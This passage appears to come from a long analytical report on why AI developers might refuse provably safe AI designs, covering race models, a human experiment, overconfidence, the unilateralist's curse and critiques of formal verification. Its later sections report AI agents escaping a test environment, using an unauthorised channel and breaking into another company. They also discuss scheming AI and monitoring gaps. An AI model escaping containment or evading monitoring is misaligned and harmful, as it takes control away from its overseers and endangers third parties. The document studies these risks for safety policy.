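The leader still wins, as it would have if both teams had kept full safety, so the added risk gained neither team anything. When e is 0.5, the race also lowers the leader's expected payoff from 1 to 0.4 and the runner-up's from 0.5 to 0.2. The leader might gladly adopt a provably safe design if it could trust the runner-up not to exploit the delay.

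Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over possible leads by drawing each team's capability at random. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, their formulas give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. With more teams, the gap between the best two is usually smaller, so the leader has less room for safety.

They also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster is only 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that knows it is only just ahead has to give up nearly all its safety, whereas a team that knows nothing chooses a moderate level. This result depends on each team choosing its safety level once, without being able to respond to what its rival does.

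### What happens when safety is cheap

In the model, one unit of safety always costs one unit of capability. The price can be made adjustable, a step that Armstrong and colleagues did not take in this form. Let a unit of safety cost k units of capability, so that a team's score is c − k × s. To overtake, the runner-up must now choose a safety level below s − D/k. The same comparison as before gives

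leader's safety = D/(k × e), or 1 if that is smaller.

When k falls from 1 to 0.2, safety requires less sacrifice, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 and the greatest enmity can move from a safety level of 0.2 to full safety. The runner-up could still overtake by cutting its own safety, but it would have to cut so much that trying would not be worthwhile, so the leader no longer has a reason to refuse full safety.

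The table shows the effect for other prices, with two teams and the greatest enmity. The last column averages over all leads, again with capabilities between 0 and 1.

| Capability cost of one unit of safety (k) | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 19% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5% |

The average falls more slowly than the second column suggests because some races are very close. At k = 0.2, a leader that is ahead by only 0.05 can maintain a safety level of just 0.25. In an exact tie, the teams give up all their safety at any k above zero. Lowering k helps every leader with some margin, but full safety requires a lead of at least k × e.

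In the formula, halving the animosity between two countries raises the leader's safety exactly as much as halving k, the disadvantage of a safe design, as long as safety is below 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought that people could do little about the importance of risk-taking, since the technology largely determines it, but they suggested favouring research paths where cutting corners gains little. Work on provably safe AI could be one of those paths if it lowers k, but it could also raise k if only slow and limited systems can be proven safe.

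### Races in which rivals can respond

Real companies can change course when a competitor speeds up, which makes restraint easier to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. Each firm can race or keep pace with safety knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

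Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium but keeping pace with safety is, so self-interest alone can restrain them. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Suppose racing makes each firm's profits grow by 10% a year, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Keeping pace with safety then reduces growth by 5 percentage points a year. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that both firms do better by keeping pace if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 5% a year. If safety advances at nine-tenths of their top speed, that threshold falls to 1%.

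Faster safety research therefore makes mutual restraint more attractive, but it does not rule out a race. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance. A racing rival's AI endangers both firms, so a firm that holds back loses profits without becoming much safer. Two firms could therefore refuse a provably safe design that requires almost no sacrifice, each because it expects the other to refuse. For anyone hoping that firms will adopt safe AI if it requires little sacrifice, this is a more serious problem than the occasional close race in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

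The two models also give different results on secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance makes a race safer, but the teams in their model can't respond to cheating. AI companies release models often and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to fit them better.

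Firms may keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share on speed. Above a critical number, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

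If nine firms are racing to build AI and their race carries a 50% chance of catastrophe, a tenth firm that stays out still faces that 50% but has no chance at the prize. If it joins and wins, its AI takes the place of a rival's, so the danger from its AI partly replaces the danger the firm already faced. This differs from the case of two countries with independent risks, where a neighbour's recklessness did not affect how much risk was worth taking. The tenth firm's position could also explain why some AI executives publicly warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology.

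*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much of the haste in AI development comes from wanting to win and how much from ignoring harm to others. In the main scenario, three labs develop AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. If they race but each uses 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance falls only to about 54%.

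When Gan removes the prize for being first but each lab still ignores the danger to the others, the gap in risk between the race and the common rule shrinks by more than 90%. That figure depends on which motive he removes first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% in a milder scenario where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe.

These figures are less informative about real labs than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's illustrative scenario. He then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose the assumed speed, and so attributed to the contest any haste that the other motives can't explain. His results show how strong the desire to win would have to be for labs to race like this, but not whether it is that strong.

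### People playing the race

In the models, players work out their best strategy and follow it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had real people play a race for money. They recruited participants online and analysed decisions from 172 pairs. Each person played a company, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time.

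A Safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. An Unsafe move also earned more points immediately. The players earned 1 point each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company that had advanced further received a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and the companies split it if they tied.

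The winner then risked losing everything it had earned. The probability of this was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. Tied players faced the same risk, but a loser kept its earnings however often it had played Unsafe.

These rules give the following average payoffs in a race of nine rounds, the expected length:

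| Player's moves | Rival's moves | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, a player who plays Unsafe once in nine rounds has only a 10% chance of losing the prize. The rival can restore the tie by also playing Unsafe once, so each player has good reason to watch the other.

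Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and these failed. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe, but it did not. They added the 10% group after seeing that people were behaving differently than their original model predicted.

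The paper is inconsistent about this added group. The caption to its main chart reports more Unsafe play at the two higher risks than at 10%, but the regression coefficients for risk and the discussion indicate less. Those coefficients are not statistically significant.

Fernández Domingos and Han's headline findings come from exploratory analysis, which they chose after their planned tests had failed. The best predictor of a player's next move was the rival's previous move. Among players who had just played Safe and were at an average position in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The association was weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in a model that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others.

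The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title implies. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to play Unsafe, but the result was significant in only one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 in the other). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was reversed. A player's earlier choices also affect both their position and their rival's behaviour, so these associations don't show that one move caused the next.

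The experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe play, because every participant had a rival. Two players who both chose Unsafe earned twice as much per round as two who both chose Safe, so people may have chosen Unsafe just for the money. A version in which some people developed the technology alone would help separate the effect of competition from the effect of higher pay.

The game is even less like the situation of AI companies. A player's Unsafe moves could destroy their own winnings but could not hurt their rival or the public. The race models are mostly about dangers that everyone shares, which could make players more cautious or, if they thought disaster was coming anyway, more reckless. The players also knew the exact risk, whereas AI developers disagree about theirs by orders of magnitude. The players were individuals competing for a few pounds in a session of about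 20 minutes, without boards, regulators or reputations to protect. Because Safe was always slower, the game cannot show whether people would choose a safe option that was as fast as the unsafe one.

In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had several language models play the original two-player game and tested a few of them in races of three to five companies. In the first five rounds of the two-player game, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. Adding companies had no consistent effect on how often the models played Unsafe.

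The models' choices may be weak evidence about strategy. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model's understanding of the game, it recalled 97% of the rules correctly but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They also replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The effect of retelling the game as a different story then depended on which letter stood for Safe, even though the payoffs were identical.

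## The view that overconfidence is the main obstacle

On this view, companies refuse provably safe AI more often because they underestimate the risk of their own systems than because they face competition. A company with no rivals might still turn down a provably safe design because it thinks its own system is safe enough. In the earlier example, the unsafe system was attractive only if the chance of catastrophe was below 4.3%. If the true chance is 20% but the company believes it is 1%, it will choose the unsafe system, worth −80 on average, over a safe one worth 100.

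### How a party comes to think it is safe enough

Some people hear the arguments for danger and don't believe them. Even AI researchers disagree widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) includes estimates of existential risk from 1,321 of them, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. That range doesn't show who is mistaken. If a company that puts the risk near zero is right, its refusal isn't overconfidence.

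Motivated reasoning is harder to correct with evidence, because the person wants the conclusion first and then looks for reasons to believe it. In his letter of October 2026, Bengio writes that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind when ChatGPT came out and he realised that the field was much further along than he had assumed.

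He mentions no competitor in this part of the letter. He wanted to continue his research, and that would have been motive enough without a race. But this is one man's recollection, in a letter meant to persuade researchers to leave the big AI companies. The letter also contains evidence for the rival explanation. It quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, on colleagues who stayed because they thought the race was happening anyway. They were resigned rather than overconfident, since they saw a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control.

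A safety proof doesn't fully protect a company from wishful thinking. The company's wishes can't affect the proof checker, but people write the specification and the world model, and a company that wants its product to pass may choose easy ones. A critic quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* has a similar worry about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the critic's view, writing one makes researchers argue for safety when they should be trying to find out whether the system is safe.

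Habituation works more slowly, as people may become a little less worried each time something goes wrong without serious harm. Suppose a company's AI agents escape from their test environment 50 times and never cause a disaster. Staff may conclude that escapes are harmless. But if each escape had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the company would still have a 61% chance of getting through all 50 without one. Over the next 50 escapes, there would be a 39% chance of at least one disaster, or more if the agents had become more capable.

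The same record also shows that the company's controls failed 50 times, which staff can easily overlook if they judge each escape only by the damage it did. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) advises people who disagree with him about AI companies to write down in advance what evidence would change their minds. Otherwise they may get used to each new development as it arrives.

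### The most optimistic party decides

A group can take too many risks even if its members are not overconfident on average. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied situations in which any one party can take an action that affects everybody. If each party acts on its own estimate of the benefits, the most optimistic one decides for all, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

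Suppose ten developers are each deciding whether to run a powerful AI system without a safety proof, and doing so would be a mistake. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it acceptable, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. With twenty developers, it is about 88%. Cutting each developer's chance of error to 1% would reduce the figure for ten developers to just under 10%.

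The developer that goes ahead will look reckless afterwards, but it may have been no more careless than the others. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each party is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Real companies also profit from going ahead, so they will probably go ahead more often than the model implies.

The 65% figure depends heavily on the developers making their errors independently. Developers who read the same research and hire one another's staff probably make many of the same mistakes. Suppose that in some fraction of cases all ten reach the same judgement, which is wrong 10% of the time, and in the remaining cases they judge independently.

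| Cases in which all ten judge alike | At least one is wrong | A majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.015% |
| Half | 38% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If developers act alone, having similar judgements makes a mistake less likely, because there are fewer chances for one of them to be unusually optimistic. If they agree to follow a majority vote, one of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose, having similar judgements makes a mistake more likely. A vote almost eliminates the problem when judgements are independent, but it achieves nothing when they are identical, because all the developers make the same mistake.

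The benefit of shared judgement can also disappear if whatever makes developers think alike makes them more optimistic. If each developer's chance of error rises to 30% and they share a judgement in half the cases, the chance that at least one goes ahead is back up to 64%, and the chance that a majority is wrong is about 17%.

AI advice could make judgements more alike. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports AI models' answers to the same question. The middle 90% of those answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human answers varied five times as much, and newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did. A company that relied on such models today would usually get an estimate above 4.3%. But if the models' estimates were too low, every company that relied on them would make the same mistake.

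Another remedy needs no communication. Before acting, each party asks what it should believe if it were the most optimistic of the group, and so demands stronger evidence. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a party that is the only one deciding should act if its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With four parties, each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

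This requires a party to believe that its judgement is no better than anyone else's. Leaders of AI companies seem unlikely to believe that. Greenblatt expects them to be more optimistic than he is about how responsibly their companies will behave, since they run them. Bengio writes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy AI morally.

Society often copes with the curse without such careful reasoning. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong (2016) uses this example in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* to argue that institutions can correct for one person's optimism. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme dangers, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. Rare disasters are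 a special problem because people's memories of the last one fade.

Critics go further, arguing that unilateral action has mostly been good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, who would have achieved little by deferring to the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of conformity might have done more harm than good in the past. The objection is strong for discoveries and protests, which others can answer or reverse, but much weaker for an AI system that might escape its developer's control, since others may get no chance to correct the mistake.

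The curse can also prevent cooperation. If an agreement to use only provably safe AI needed every developer to join, the developer with the lowest opinion of it could block it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this is mathematically the same problem with the sign reversed.

### Why developers may adopt only cheap measures

Greenblatt doubts that AI companies will hold back their most powerful systems until they can make a very strong safety case, as many safety researchers hoped they would. His standard is a thorough, auditable argument that a company's AI has less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime. If, within four years, companies build AI that outperforms top human experts, he puts the chance that they make such a case below 20%.

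His reason is partly technical. A company would have to rule out that its AI was scheming (secretly working against it). Greenblatt thinks that even if all the evidence looked favourable, which he considers unlikely, he might still put the chance of scheming at about 3%. Lowering that estimate about twelvefold, to 0.25%, would take another strong argument. The company would also have to protect the AI from theft by the most capable governments, which he thinks no company could do in that time without crippling its productivity.

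He expects companies to delay only briefly for safety and to spend a small or moderate share of their resources on it. He does not expect them to wait until they can meet the standard, because that would take many years and they would no longer be leading developers. He thinks companies probably wouldn't stop even if they believed they were creating a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year, which compounds to 40% over a decade. Some might stop if their leaders thought the risk was above 50%.

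If he is right, a proof will have to be cheap and ready when developers need it. But his argument is only partly about overconfidence. He expects companies to knowingly accept a 5% annual risk, mainly because of competition, and a company that does so has not underestimated the risk. He also thinks a relatively responsible company should often keep going, because it could use its AI to reduce the dangers created by others.

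Some safety researchers think the field rarely admits how little delay companies will accept, because the people who know have reasons to keep quiet. An employee who said how little delay their company would accept would make it look reckless. Safety advocates outside the companies worry that openly discussing measures that cause little delay will make those measures seem sufficient. They may also hope that a large demand will make a smaller one look reasonable.

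These motives could explain the silence, but they don't prove that companies would refuse anything expensive. Greenblatt has somewhat better evidence. A company that meant to pause could publish a clear policy and ask its employees to hold it to that policy, and in early 2025 he knew of no company that had done this.

### Whether a warning shot cures complacency

If overconfidence is the main obstacle, a frightening accident might remove it. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, argued that society tends to respond to threats only after they cause harm, but that citizens and politicians then quickly demand protection. They expected an AI cyberattack that brought down a power grid or the financial system to create huge demand for secure infrastructure. They advised preparing proven designs and small working demonstrations in advance. They cited a prediction market that gave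 a 29% chance of an AI "warning shot" before October 20, 2026.

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". No power grid or bank went down, so the incident was much milder than the attack Goldhaber and Omohundro had imagined and is a weak test of their prediction.

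OpenAI's account contains some of the best evidence for overconfidence. The company already had safeguards for its public products and monitored many of its training runs, but it had not extended either to these tests. It later found its standard ChatGPT setup could make such attacks over a hundred times less likely. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards partly to measure what its models could do, but monitoring need not have interfered with that. Competition alone poorly explains why OpenAI left off a safeguard it already had, though haste may have contributed.

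The evidence for habituation is weaker. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. In early July, security staff dealt with an outage the agents had caused, and the tests resumed. But the leaders of that response did not know how significant the earlier behaviour was. This looks more like a failure to pass on a warning than habituation to warnings.

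OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, moved staff to safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. It reported significant costs and delays. This response counts against the strongest version of the claim that companies adopt only cheap measures, although OpenAI acted after the break-in and was already resuming some work.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. In Straight Arrow News's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins said that OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an apology second. A warning from the company responsible is easy to discount this way because the same event advertises how capable its models are.

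California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and said the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI answered that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If that is true, greed or rivalry would explain its conduct better than disbelief in the danger.

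The accident clearly created demand for safety, but mostly for containment, disclosure and better cyber defences. More than 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards and record failures, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million in computing power for defence. DW reported that a group of large technology companies wanted new security tools and public money for essential services.

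Bengio came closer to asking for a different kind of AI. He argued in September that such behaviour could become more severe as AI improves unless developers change how they train their most advanced models. He therefore considers better cybersecurity only part of the answer. After the attack, Canada and Germany promised LawZero money for research into a safer design, but the funding does not commit any developer to using that design.

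In June, a month before the attack, the US standards agency NIST (2026) published a mathematical proof to support its advice to monitor and update AI systems constantly. Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitoring, but alongside a proof that the system is safe.

Goldhaber and Omohundro's prediction has therefore been only partly tested. No provably safe general-purpose model existed for anyone to buy in response to the attack. Formally verified isolation software was a more realistic goal, because "nothing leaves this environment" is a far simpler specification than "this model does no harm", and engineers had already verified an operating-system kernel. The agents escaped through unknown flaws in a software service that OpenAI had let them use, so a proof would have had to cover that service too. The remedies in OpenAI's August post include stronger isolation and continuous testing against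 simulated attacks, but not formal verification.

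## The view that a party can reasonably refuse

A party can take the danger of AI seriously, study provably safe designs closely and still reject them. It may doubt that the proof would make anyone safer, or it may trust the proof but object to living under limits that someone else wrote.

### What a proof leaves out

Engineers had a formal guarantee that the software on NASA's Perseverance lander would run as designed, but not that the craft would land safely on Mars or that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. Andrew Dickson uses this example in a post on the limits of formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a system does what it should. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, quotes and answers his objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

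Dickson argues that any proof about the physical world will be about a simplified and uncertain model of it, and will hold at best for a short time. Even a short-lived proof would need very detailed data about the starting conditions. He expects AI to help with finding proofs but much less with building models and specifications, and he fears that an AI able to do those jobs would come too late. He also asks how a buyer could know that the machine on the desk is the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden backdoor. Ammann answers this last question by proposing to combine the proof with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

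On the main point, Ammann replies that a model can support a guarantee without being exact, as long as everything in it is true. Suppose a cartridge for the painkiller pump might hold up to twice its labelled strength. The engineer can build this into the world model and have the program count every dose double. No patient then gets more than 10 milligrams in an hour, but a patient with an ordinary cartridge gets at most 5. If a cartridge might hold any strength, the only dose the program can prove safe is zero.

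Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a software-testing tool used by about a million developers, thinks the useful cases will be rare. Commenting on Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that such cautious models can be both true and informative, and dismissed the programme as vaporware. He had turned down an offer to co-author Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, though he supports research on it as one approach among several. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objected that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

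He also complained that supporters talk about simple, well-understood systems when they argue that proof is feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that it is necessary. Ammann's post partly supports this complaint. She recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, but considers it a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. She also argues that securing the grid would leave a rogue AI with fewer ways to do harm, even without any proof about chatbots.

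Even a computer chip, which people design from start to finish, can behave differently from the model used in a proof about it. In the rowhammer attack, a program rapidly changes the memory cells on either side of a protected cell until electrical interference flips its value. A proof that the program can never write to that cell would still be correct, but the cell's data would have changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give this example in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer no, and they think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle. They would accept some justified risk without a proof, but they expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with present knowledge. They would therefore turn down the proof, but they would not be holdouts, because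 they would not run the unsafe system either.

Steve Omohundro, who proposed proof-carrying AI with Tegmark, accepts much of this. He wrote under *Provably Safe AI* that any security claim holds only against a specified class of attackers, and that a full defence against rowhammer would probably need a model of the memory chip's physics. Engineers could then rewrite programs to provably avoid the dangerous pattern of memory accesses. He also agrees that safety depends on the whole system, and wants makers of self-driving cars to supply checkable certificates that cover every level of it.

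His main reply is that a complex system with no proof of safety is probably unsafe, because a powerful AI will find whatever flaws its designers missed. This is a good answer to anyone who plans to run an unverified system instead. It is a weaker answer to someone who thinks the specification itself is wrong. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* emphasises that a proof only gives assurance that a program matches its specification, which may still fail to match the world.

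### A specification for a biology laboratory

As an exercise, Hatfield-Dodds asked supporters to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt. Esvelt is an MIT biologist known for his work on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. His work is useful partly because it alters living things in ways nobody has tried before, so a rule against unfamiliar or self-spreading DNA would stop it.

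Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk that Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking DNA synthesiser would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never meant a machine to judge which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser makes nothing else, even if an AI tries to trick it. This goal is far more achievable, but it leaves the hard part to the board, which has to decide without help from the proof whether a new sequence Esvelt asks for is dangerous.

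Ammann offers a rule that a computer could apply to new sequences. Dickson had claimed that nobody can predict how harmful a virus will be without simulating an entire human body. Ammann thinks it would be enough to compare each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and to model whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus cannot infect people. She admits that the rule would block some helpful gene therapies, which need to enter cells to work. It would also allow a virus that attacks only wheat.

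| Specification | Useful work it could block | Harm it could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Make nothing on a list of known pathogens | Vaccine research on those pathogens | New pathogens |
| Make only sequences that a board has approved | New research, until the board approves it | Anything the board approves by mistake |
| Make nothing that could help a virus enter human cells | Some gene therapies | Diseases of crops and livestock |

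Combining the rules would close some of the gaps but block more research. A laboratory that treats patients with gene therapy would have a sound reason to refuse the third rule, and a better proof would not remove that reason.

AI has made specifications easier to write, but the results are not yet reliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when AI translates ordinary language into formal rules, the result is usually well formed but often has the wrong meaning. A flawless proof that a system follows the wrong rule can be worse than no proof if people trust it. One reader of *Provably Safe AI* who had worked on security proofs in cryptography recalled that the field took decades to define much simpler concepts.

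### The bet on a lock

Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that nobody would make a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked. The lock was one of the demonstration projects in *Provably Safe AI*, and he thought it a neat test of the whole approach. Omohundro said he wasn't into betting, and that he was claiming such projects should happen, not that they would. Another supporter, apparently Omohundro's co-author Ben Goldhaber, staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

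Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless somebody has formally proved that a lock design resists mechanical picking and made at least three matching copies. If they have, experts get until the end of 2027 to pick the lock, and they may study the design beforehand. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one of them succeeds and loses if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

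The supporter later put his chances of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He needs about a 9% chance to break even at these odds. In early December 2026 there was still no public sign of a qualifying lock, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win when the first deadline passes on December 31.

His victory would be better evidence about demand for such a lock than about whether one is possible, because he also wins if nobody tries to make one. Burglars can open many front doors in seconds with a filed-down key and a mallet, and a lock is far simpler than an AI system, yet apparently nobody thought a provably unpickable one worth the effort.

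The bettors also ran into the specification problem. One reader asked whether "picking" would include using an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its shape. Another answered that finding a good definition was a large part of the difficulty, and that an arbiter should judge it afterwards. Omohundro would want a design that resists even the electronic key, and suggested separating the part of the lock that reads a key from the part that checks it.

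### How much doubt justifies refusal

Doubting a proof is not enough to justify running something more dangerous. In the earlier example, a safe system was worth 100, an unsafe one was worth 150, and a catastrophe counted as a loss of 1,000. Suppose the proof removes only a share r of the danger. If the unsafe system has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the proven system has a chance of (1 − r) × p. The unsafe system is then better only when p is below 50/(50 + 1,100r).

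| Share of the danger the proof removes | Unsafe system attractive below |
|---|---|
| All | 4.3% |
| 90% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 31% |
| None | Any risk |

A party that expects the proof to miss half the danger should still adopt the proven system if it thinks the unsafe one's risk is above 8.3%. To refuse on these grounds alone, it has to believe either that the danger is small or that the proof is almost worthless. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds think that, in the near future, proofs will do little against the worst dangers, so they could consistently refuse. Most milder doubts would justify keeping other safeguards alongside the proof, as Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

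The calculation leaves out how a certificate changes the behavior of the people who hold it. If a proof halves the risk of each task, but the operator feels safe enough to give the system twice as many dangerous tasks, the total risk is about the same as before. A hospital might stop checking on patients once it had the pump with the dose limit. A party that expects this of its own staff has a real reason to hesitate.

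### Limits that serve whoever writes them

Even a perfect proof guarantees only that a system stays within its specification, which somebody has to write. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) made a related argument against plans to license the development of powerful models. He wrote that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen because nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. In his view, the only way to make it safe is to deny people access to the model itself and let them use it through a restricted service.

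The few people with full access then have an enormous advantage. If AI becomes very powerful, rivals will be desperate to get the same access, whether by spending the roughly $100 million that Howard thought training a model would cost or by theft, bribery and blackmail. The most powerful technology would end up with the very rich and the unscrupulous. A licensing board that decided who could build it might become the most powerful group in the world. Howard would rather spread access widely, make people liable for harmful uses, and secure sensitive equipment.

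Howard was writing about licences and restricted services, and his argument applies to some provably safe designs more than others. If a company sells a model behind a verified filter but runs the same model without the filter in its own offices, it has the advantage he describes. Chips that run only certified code would restrict the company too, but they would give great power to whoever issues the certificates. A DNA synthesiser that makes only approved sequences is much closer to what Howard wants, since he suggested hardening DNA printers as a smaller, less invasive job than restricting the world's computers.

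The weakest part of his argument is the claim that models do harm only when somebody uses them, so developing one can't be harmful. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. Rules about products and customers might never have applied to those tests.

Bengio has a similar worry about his own design. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands. LawZero has appointed a board, which includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, to help decide whom to work with and how to share the research. But the board can't control a government that builds its own version from the published papers. Reliable control might even make AI more attractive to a dictator, who would no longer have to fear that the system would turn on the regime. Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through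 arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the benefits of advanced AI depend on solving the coordination problem as well as the control problem.

Governments have further reasons to avoid limits set by a foreign or private supplier. The supplier could change the specification in an update, or its home government could order it to. If the specification is public, an enemy can read what the system will never do. If a foreign company carries out the regular re-verification that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, it can shut down another country's systems by declining to pass them. The Pentagon has already rejected Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, though that dispute did not involve proofs.

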